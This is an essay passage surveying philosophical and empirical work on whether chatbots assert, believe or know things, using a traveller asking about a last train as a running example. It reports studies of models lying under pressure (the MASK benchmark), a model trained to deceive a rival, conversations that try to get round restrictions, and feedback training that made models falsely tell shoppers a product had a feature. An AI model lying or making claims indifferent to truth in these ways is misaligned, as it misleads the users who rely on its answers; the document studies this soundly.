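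A third objection is that asserting something requires thinking about other minds, which chatbots cannot do, at least when producing answers. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, and to do so partly because he recognises that intention. Williams and Bayne grant that models reasoned unreliably about minds in the studies they cite, but those studies tested models much weaker than today's. They also point out that adults often get by with cruder cues when they talk. A busy clerk who answers "23:40" without thinking about what is in the traveller's mind has still told her the time.

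More generally, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspected in 2021 that current theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", meaning that the theories depend on incidental features of human communication. They predicted that once theorists set those features aside, they would find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop such a theory and show that it was better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever did neither.

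The complaint is persuasive against Grice's three intentions, which seem to exclude much ordinary human talk. It is weaker against a requirement that explains why hearers can rely on assertions, since both machines and people would have to meet it to give hearers the same assurance.

### Having something to lose

The fourth objection is based on such a requirement. Pagin, who criticises accounts like Williamson's, points out that if a norm makes assertion what it is, nobody can assert anything unless that norm is in force and applies to the utterance. The objection adds that no such norm applies to chatbots. The reason Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give in *AI assertion* is that the people who deal with a chatbot cannot sanction it. Saying instead that chatbots cannot understand a norm or intend to follow it would repeat one of the earlier objections.

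Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for being able to assert. First, a system's outputs must have descriptive functions, which roughly means that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model trained only to predict text does not meet this requirement, but one also trained for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to what a source supports), may meet it. Second, those who interact with the system must be able to sanction it, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that even the further-trained models do not meet this requirement. Williams and Bayne divide the second requirement into three conditions.

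1. Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track how reliable a chatbot is. Human ratings during training affect its later answers, so some chatbots may also be sensitive to how credible people find them. But losing credibility can be bad for a chatbot only if it has interests. Butlin and Viebahn think that a system probably must be conscious or care about something to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

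One argument that interests matter uses an imagined thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button sanctions it. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer lacks much else besides interests. It cannot defend a reading or switch from stating to storytelling, and it has nothing like abstract beliefs. If we imagine adding these abilities one by one, it becomes less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. This is a fair reply, because the example doesn't isolate the effect of lacking interests. That would take a system with all the other abilities but no interests, and a chatbot may be such a system.

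There is also a direct argument for the requirement. The traveller can rely on the clerk partly because the clerk would face consequences for being careless. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes this point, saying that people who assert something in public should "stake some reputation" on it. But concern for reputation is only one thing that can make a speaker more accurate. Developers can also make a model more accurate by retraining it, whether or not it has anything to lose.

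However, retraining does not give the traveller anyone to hold to account. Schlangen (2025) makes this his main point in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*. He holds that an assertion entitles the hearer to rely on the claim because the speaker is committed to it, and that a commitment must have consequences if broken. In his view, only a person, who has reasons to look after herself, can face such consequences, whereas a company owns its chatbot and can restore it from a backup. He calls what chatbots produce assertion′, which can change what a hearer believes but gives her no right to rely on it. He sees only "some semblance of accountability", and only in the aggregate, when users abandon an unreliable chatbot or its developers retrain it.

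Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from Robert Brandom's view that asserting is an action. They argue that giving and evaluating reasons therefore requires moral agency, so nobody can hold a machine to account for its claims. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people take on in speech are interpersonal, so they are hard to transfer to a chatbot's owner. Small children are a difficulty for all these views, because they seem to tell us things long before they are full moral agents or have reputations to protect.

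### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that chatbots lack a proper regard for the person they are answering. He uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech by which people pass on knowledge directly, giving their word as part of a joint inquiry.

1. To be a cooperative speaker, one must have discursive respect for the hearer. This is a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly.
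2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they cannot be cooperative speakers.
3. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do, and this requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
4. Present language models therefore cannot assert anything.

Almotahari illustrates a lack of discursive respect with a scene at a train station. He asks a stranger who looks lost whether he needs help finding something. The stranger says yes and starts to explain, but Almotahari interrupts to say he was just curious and wishes him luck.

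The most disputable step is the claim that models cannot have discursive respect, and Almotahari argues for it indirectly. When one person in a cooperative conversation respects the other's goal, the other ought to do the same, or he is taking advantage of her. You would owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walked away while she was mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had nothing like discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have owed it some in return.

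But what we owe someone depends on more than how they treat us. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them "feel small". Suppose a system took perfect account of the traveller's aims, told her about a late bus as well as the last train, and could not be hurt by anything. She could close the tab without wronging it because she could not harm it, so the absence of a wrong would not show that it had failed to cooperate. Almotahari also allows that an adult can respect a very young child's conversational goals without being owed the same respect in return. If the child's nature can cancel the child's obligation to the adult, a chatbot's nature might also cancel the user's obligation to it.

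Almotahari also replies to Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion if an employee makes it but not if a computer does, when it has the same function and people learn from it in the same way. He says people learn from it differently, because the employee is cooperating with them, at least if she is not just performing a mindless task. Yet passengers learn the gate number just as well from a bored announcer as from a conscientious one, and on his narrow definition the bored one may not be asserting anything. A technical term can be that narrow, but a chatbot could then fail his test and still assert in the ordinary, broader sense.

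### Whether the words mean anything

Both sides have so far assumed that the words on the traveller's screen mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produced them with the right intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. If they are right, the model's "At 23:40" is neither true nor false, even when the train leaves at 23:25.

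Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant, however others understood her. They apply the same point to the choice of language, since "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of each kind of bat, one of which explains why she spoke as she did.

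Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that contact with a community of speakers can be enough for a speaker's words to refer. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Though she knew nothing about Peano before, she has said something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy at least intends to use the name as others do, unlike someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also holds that chatbots' utterances express propositions and can be true or false. It points out that earlier defenders of this view thought it required radical changes to the philosophy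 of language and mind.

The intentions that give words meaning may not have to belong to whatever produces the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* has the meaning Rachel Carson gave the book, though a photocopier intends nothing. A station departures board can show a combination of trains and times that nobody composed, but it is still meaningful because the rail company set it up to give information about trains. Developers likewise intend people to read a chatbot's output as English, which could settle what language it is in, but not which kind of bat it is about. The rest of the conversation usually leaves no doubt about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that readers are then choosing the most useful interpretation and pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and agree that people can gain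 knowledge from it.

The premise that models cannot have the right intentions is the more disputable of the two. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. The model does start with the same code, but it then recalculates its representation of each token using the preceding text, so "bat" ends up with a different representation after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. They also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens. But Williams and Bayne cite studies that found, in models trained only on text, internal structures corresponding to structures in the world.

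Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer a thought experiment that is harder to answer. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and produces text with the same statistical patterns as English text. A model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as a model trained on English, so nothing inside it would make its words English rather than English*. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that facts outside a person's head help determine what her words mean. If the same is true of a model, its words could be English because it was trained on English text.

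### Make-believe and proto-assertion

Even if chatbots do not assert anything, we have to explain why talking to one seems so much like conversation. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users are playing a game of make-believe. He agrees that the outputs have no literal meaning, but thinks they have a meaning within the game, in which a fictional character is speaking.

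Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how easily such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory replies that if she had taken the program for a person, she should have believed that she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was like someone who cries at the theatre, and she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

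People can also learn about the real world from such games. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and so learns where the town is. Similarly, on this account, the traveller imagines that a character has answered her question, and she can learn the time of the train if the system is reliable. Mallory says the same of pocket calculators, which we treat as answering our questions about sums. He accepts that some people believe the bot is a person, so he does not claim that every user is pretending.

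He presents the choice as between believing that a chatbot is an agent and make-believing that it is, and thinks make-believe is more plausible. But a user may do neither. Someone who reads a thermometer need not imagine that anyone is telling her the temperature, and the traveller may use her phone the same way. Williams and Bayne also object that fictionalism treats chatbots as merely better props than calculators, and so leaves out a real difference between them. For example, if a model outputs the old time when asked to read out the notice and the new time when asked about tonight's train, that difference comes from how the model works, not from what the user imagines.

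Williams and Bayne propose instead that chatbots are proto-asserters, as toddlers are. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says, "Zoo!", it is not clear whether she has asserted that she went there. She may have only a confused idea of what a zoo is and little grasp of what her listener knows, and losing credibility would not be bad for her in any robust sense. But she can learn from correction, as when someone tells her that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. On this view, the abilities that assertion requires develop gradually, and a proto-asserter has only some of them or has them only in part. Williams and Bayne therefore treat the four objections as evidence that chatbots assert only partially, rather than not at all.

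Green and Michel doubt that anyone can partly perform a speech act; nobody half promises, for example. But even if each act is all or nothing, the abilities it requires can develop gradually, and there may be no sharp point at which a child has enough of them to perform it.

A more practical problem is that proto-asserters may lack different things. The toddler has been to the zoo and may well want her father to know it, but she couldn't explain how a zoo differs from a farm. A chatbot can explain the difference, but it has not been to the zoo and may have no desire to inform anyone. Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots and toddlers have different strengths, so a hearer can't tell what she can count on just from knowing that a speaker is a proto-asserter.

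### Facts about models and definitions of assertion

Butlin and Viebahn agree with Williams and Bayne about many of the facts. Both pairs think that further training may give a model's outputs the function of informing people, and that chatbots cannot be sanctioned in the way people can. Yet only Williams and Bayne count chatbots as borderline asserters. More research on how models work could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what assertion requires. For each dispute, the table separates questions about how models work from questions about what assertion requires.

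| Subject of dispute | Question about models | Question about assertion or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Do they draw the right inferences from a sentence? | Is partial understanding enough? |
| Intentions | Do any internal states guide output as intentions do? | Must a speaker have full intentions? |
| The hearer's mind | Do they keep track of what a user knows and needs? | Must a speaker reason about other minds? |
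| Sanctions | Can anything be bad for them? | Must a speaker have something to lose? |
| Cooperation | Do they adjust answers to a user's goals? | Does cooperation require an attitude that we ought to return? |
| Literal meaning | Do they represent what words stand for? | Must whatever produces the words intend a meaning? |

Researchers can test whether a model keeps track of what a user needs. Whether anything can be bad for the model is a much harder question, because no standard test would show that.

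Whether a language model asserts anything can depend more on the definition of assertion than on any of these facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts of assertion, which treat norms as essential to it, from descriptive ones. Pagin's descriptive account defines an assertion by how hearers respond to the surface features of an utterance, so on his account the traveller has little reason to treat her phone's answer differently from a clerk's. Schlangen claims that his argument works at least for accounts based on commitments or constitutive rules.

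Marsili's definition requires a speaker to respond to fair challenges and to be open to criticism for a falsehood. A model can defend or withdraw its answer when the traveller asks "How do you know?" If the answer was false, she can also press a button to complain, but this may criticise the model no more than pressing the thermometer's button criticises the thermometer. If so, the model is like Marsili's speaker in a debating contest, who only has to defend her thesis. Unlike an audience that knows it is watching a debate, the traveller asked a plain question and may take the answer as she would a clerk's.

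## Whether language models believe what they say

When a clerk says "At 23:40", the traveller normally assumes that he believes it. Whether she can assume the same of the model on her phone depends on what it would mean for a model to believe something, and on how anyone could compare that belief with the model's output.

A model trained to predict text might still have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths. People still track the truth about many things because it helps them. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does the same.

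### Looking inside the model

A standard way to find out what a person believes is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change any number in an open model's computation, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to determine its output. They accept that many theories of belief, such as dispositional ones, don't require such a state, but they look for one for the practical reason that a model's behaviour gives limited evidence.

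The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that estimates whether a sentence is true from the numbers a model computes while processing it. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list many times. The probe receives one of these lists, but not the sentence. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the list had only two numbers, typically (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 3) for false ones. Weights of 1 and −1 would give totals of 2 and −2, which the usual formula converts to scores of 0.88 and 0.12. In practice the list has thousands of numbers, and researchers find the weights using sentences they already know to be true or false.

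A probe that works on new sentences shows that something in the model's internal activity correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that an internal state must meet four requirements, each to some degree, to count as belief-like.

- **Accuracy.** It must mostly mark truths as true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. This rules out states that have nothing to do with truth, which could not help to explain why the model does well.
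- **Coherence.** Its marks must be logically consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to compound sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. This rules out states that depend on wording.
- **Uniformity.** The same method must be able to read it on every subject, from cities to plants. This rules out a patchwork of separate signals, which would not let anyone find out what the model believes about a new subject.
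- **Use.** The model must draw on it to produce output. This rules out information that is present but idle. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter the state so that it marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using the state.

Early probes show why no single requirement is enough. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences without the word "not", such as "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. Burns and colleagues relied on coherence, which researchers can test without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. However, other properties, such as being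 what most Westerners believe, can be just as coherent as truth.

More test sentences won't easily solve this, because researchers can only score a probe on settled questions, where what is true is usually also widely accepted and easy to look up. On contested questions, a claim can be true without being widely accepted or easy to look up, but nobody can score the probe on those questions.

### Truth, or something close to it

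Later work has made some progress on coherence and uniformity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on short question answering, though consistent signals appeared only in the more capable models it tested. It still warns that the probes may not measure truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes what models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in their training data. If that is right, a model could mark a popular misconception as true. The state could still be a belief, since people also come to believe what they hear most often, but it would be poorly supported.

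A probe can also track the answer that the situation calls for instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret setting, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true setting and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Similarly, someone who learned to read a clerk's face only on days when he told the truth couldn't tell whether a certain look showed what he believed or what he was about to say.

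With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true setting. Jayabahu measured how often a probe scored a random case where the setting was 1 above a random case where it was 0, so guessing would give 0.5. One model had learned from rewards to deceive the rival every time. On its conversations with rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006, so it almost always ranked the two cases the wrong way round. The model's internal activity still contained information about the true setting, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity. That information may not have been a belief, however, because the prompt stated the setting and the probe may have been reading a stored copy.

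*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes tests in which a model read prewritten conversations that involved role-play or attempts to get round its restrictions. The model's internal signal separating factual from non-factual answers stayed roughly the same for general facts. On questions tied to the conversation it inverted, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. The inversion alone doesn't establish whether the model's view of those questions changed or the signal followed the answer that the conversation called for.

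*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares the truth signal that probes find inside models with how the models behave. The researchers had models play historical figures and tested false claims that those figures would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Just telling a model to play the part made it answer in character, with little change in the truth signal. They also trained models in three ways and scaled the signal so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They tested behaviour by checking whether a model stood by a claim when challenged ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree") and whether it reasoned from the claim to answer a further question.

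| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth signal | Stood by claims | Reasoned from claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| On the character's voice, worldview and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| On narrow harmful examples that make a model harmful more generally | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The harmful model was tested on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. The model in the second row usually defended its character's false claims and reasoned from them, which on a dispositional account is much of what it takes to believe them. Yet its truth signal had moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. Researchers who measured only its behaviour and researchers who measured only the signal could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what it believed.

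### Statements under pressure

Outsiders can't probe most commercial models, so another approach is to treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* with 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

1. They put the model in a realistic situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, and record what it states.
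2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict or show that the model doesn't know, it has "no belief".
3. They use another model to identify the position taken in each answer. A program then compares the statement with the belief, to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts, to measure accuracy.

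A model in the position of the misled clerk would therefore be honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts an established belief, and their honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. The table gives their results for five of the models. The "neither" column is the remainder after honest answers and lies, and covers evasions, refusals and cases of no belief.

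| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63 per cent of the examples. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. The difference between honesty and accuracy is the more lasting result, because a test that measured only accuracy would have made the models trained with more computing power look more honest.

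A model can score highly for honesty partly because it often makes no statement or has no consistent belief to contradict. This helps explain why Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table, scores 86.9 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4, though Llama was explicitly honest far less often. Among only the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies, Llama was honest in 51 per cent and Claude in 64. To check for this problem, Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief. The link between computing power and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear, except on the test with ten attempts, where they found no correlation.

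"Lied" may also be too strong a word for some of the cases. Some prompts ask for text that someone else could use to deceive an audience. The benchmark includes the intent to mislead in the situation but doesn't check whether the model has it. A model that drafts a false press statement may be more like the copywriter with the toothpaste advertisement than the liar on the platform. Ren and colleagues partly address this by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched their verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its falsehoods, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive, because a copywriter could recognise them too.

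The neutral answers are also only outputs. Friedl and colleagues worry about systems that say whatever people would judge true, and such a system could give perfectly consistent answers without reporting its own best guess. The benchmark also compares a statement made in one conversation with a belief inferred from other conversations. If a model's internal state can change with the conversation, its statement might match its state at the time even when it contradicts that belief.

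### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters into a number. For each of a set of statements, they record the probability that the model gives to its being true, which they treat as its belief, and whether the model explicitly claims that it is true or false. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

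r = (M₁ − M₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average belief in statements that the model claims are true, and M₀ the average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. Suppose three speakers have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere speaker | Consistent liar | Indifferent speaker |
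|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | "True" | "False" | "True" |
| B | 0.8 | "True" | "False" | "False" |
| C | 0.2 | "False" | "True" | "False" |
| D | 0.1 | "False" | "True" | "True" |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the sincere speaker, M₁ is 0.85, M₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99. The liar reverses every claim, which changes only the sign of r. The index ignores the sign, so both score close to zero. That is the right score for the liar, because anyone who knew his beliefs could predict what he would say. The sign of r distinguishes him from the sincere speaker. The indifferent speaker's average belief is 0.5 whether she calls a claim true or false, so her claims carry no information about her beliefs.

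The index does not reflect how strong the beliefs are. If a speaker gives two statements a probability of 0.51 and two others 0.49, and asserts whichever way she leans, r is exactly 1 and the index is 0. This is the best possible score, although she is hardly better informed than the bluffer. Few speakers could be more indifferent to the truth than one who calls every statement true, but the index cannot score such a speaker because there is no M₀ to put in the formula.

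Liang and colleagues used the index to study training on human feedback. In their simulated marketplace, an assistant advises a shopper who wants a certain feature. The assistant may have information that a product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information. After training for the shopper's immediate satisfaction, the models' index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Llama-3-8B's claims that a product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when it had no information, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when it had information that the product lacked the feature.

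The model's beliefs, as measured by its multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. The experiment shows that training can change what a model claims without a matching change in what it would answer if asked directly. It used small models and rewarded them for a customer's immediate satisfaction, so the result may not hold for all training on feedback.

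### Measures that disagree

MASK measures belief from repeated answers, the Bullshit Index from probabilities, and probes from internal activity. If these all measured the same thing, they should change together. Tran (2026) tested this in *Not One Belief* by following four signals through the same conversations after a user had replied to the model's answer. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, were as follows.

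- The confidence that it stated in words fell as the conversation went on, even when its answers were getting no worse.
- The probability of the words in its answer often rose on the same turns.
- A truth probe, fitted to its first answers and then left unchanged, rose both when it kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one.
- The probability that it gave to "true" when asked to judge its own answer barely moved, unless the user talked it into a wrong answer.

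So the probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. On questions the probe had not seen, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it failed on four other models. The disagreement between the signals matters more here. Tran argues that signals that respond to different things and disagree about the same conversation can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence.

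A stable answer is not necessarily a belief worth relying on. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Further asking, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the wording. But users could also get it to abandon correct answers by stating plausible wrong ones, so it did not need evidence to change its answer.

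### Judging what other speakers believe

Other experiments test whether models understand that speakers normally believe what they assert. *Assertion and Belief* uses Moore's paradox, with sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," made from 200 simple propositions. It asked 12 models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said such a sentence, and then asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

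In another condition, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet in class and then adds her comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for those that did not. It raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively, so most of the change occurred because Robin was no longer vouching for what she said, not because she was in a classroom.

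The researchers then asked each model what Robin might say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. Suppose she has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. The belief norm allows her to say that it isn't safe, and the justification norm allows her to say that it is. Most of the models predicted that she would say what she believed. But when given the sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", many of them inferred that she was in exactly this situation, where, according to their own answers, she would never say it.

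So the models expected speakers to follow a belief norm but did not use it to interpret speech. When they reasoned first, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. They may have been recalling a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin had in mind, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning.

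The experiment tests how models judge an imagined speaker, not how they behave themselves. A model could expect Robin to say only what she believes and still assert things it does not believe, just as a liar can know that people expect sincerity.

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether 24 models could distinguish what a person believes from what is true. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering 10 per cent. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false. When the believer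 was someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. *Belief in the Machine*, a leaderboard for an earlier version of the study, adds that models did not firmly grasp that nobody can know a falsehood.

The difference between "I" and "Mary" suggests that the models did have the concept of a false belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) better explains the failures. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher for false claims. When models checked the facts in their reasoning, they were right about only 25.1 per cent of false beliefs, compared with 75.8 per cent when they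 didn't.

Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for expressions like "I believe" and "I think". It seems that the models could often report the user's belief but had instead been judging whether it was true. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had beliefs of its own, because a program could accurately record what its users believed without believing any of it.

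### Claims with no belief behind them

On some questions, a model may have no belief to compare with what it says. Its answers may change whenever someone rephrases the question, and its internal signals may be incoherent or have no influence on its output. If so, the model is neither sincere nor insincere when it answers that question.

The Bullshit Index cannot score a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the model's beliefs, which in this case is zero. MASK's honesty score does not reveal when a model lacks a belief, because it treats that model the same as one that told the truth.

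Suppose the model on the traveller's phone has no timetable. It answers "At 23:40", but would have said 23:15 or 23:52 if she had worded her question differently. Because it has no belief about the train's time, it has neither lied to her nor told her what it believes. It might still have a stable, belief-like state about whether it has tonight's timetable. In that case, although no time it gave her could be a sincere answer, "I don't have the timetable" could be.

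## How often models claim what they do not know, and why

If knowledge requires belief, a model that has no belief about when the last train leaves doesn't know the time. On many other questions, a model gives the same correct answer no matter how people ask. Whether it knows those answers depends on what knowledge requires besides a true and stable answer.

### Reliable output and responsiveness to evidence

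A process reliabilist asks how often the process behind an answer gets things right. If a model names capital cities correctly 998 times in 1,000, the reliabilist can say it knows that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, even if it cannot give reasons, provided it has some state that counts as a belief. But the result depends on how we describe the process. The same model may get only 6 per cent of last-train times right, so "answering questions" is too broad a description to settle what it knows. "Naming the capital of Chad" is too narrow, since any model that always answers that one question correctly would count as perfectly reliable.

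Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that models know anything. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, guided by the model's probabilities. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so an answer is true only when the likely path matches the facts or something outside the model constrains it. They use the term "Epistemia" for the effect on readers, in which plausible text gives people the feeling of knowing something without the work of judging it.

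A reliabilist could accept the random walk and still reject the conclusion, because she cares about how much of the probability falls on true continuations, and why. If training on accurate text and checked answers has put 99.8 per cent of the probability on "N'Djamena", the answer's match with the facts is not a coincidence.

When people misjudge something, they face correction from the world, other people and institutions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes what a system built on a language model would need to be corrected in the same way. Reynolds calls an output "answerable" if a mismatch with the facts can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model trained only on text can inherit some of this, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability, because people checked and corrected much of what they wrote, and training may preserve the effects.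 Live answerability requires a way for new mismatches to affect the system's current output.

Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory test has logs, standards and later checks that can expose an error. A text-only model may produce the same sentence, with the same meaning, because such numbers are common in that kind of writing. The model's sentence may also be true, but the model has no way to detect an error if it is not.

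When the operator moves the last train from 23:40 to 23:25, a model that learned the old timetable in training goes on producing 23:40. If developers connect the model to the live departures feed, its answer can reflect the change. Without the feed, asking the model to check its answer three times would not help, because all three checks would draw on the same old timetable. Reynolds therefore requires a sufficiently independent check before crediting a system with "corrective control", the ability to detect a new error and repair it. This ability belongs to the whole arrangement of model, records, tools and reviewers that can affect the answer.

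The account also predicts that access to records will help most with questions that need records, and that training on people's preferences will make a model more pleasant to talk to before it ties the model's claims more closely to the facts. Reynolds accepts that the distinctions would be in doubt if every such addition helped equally with every task.

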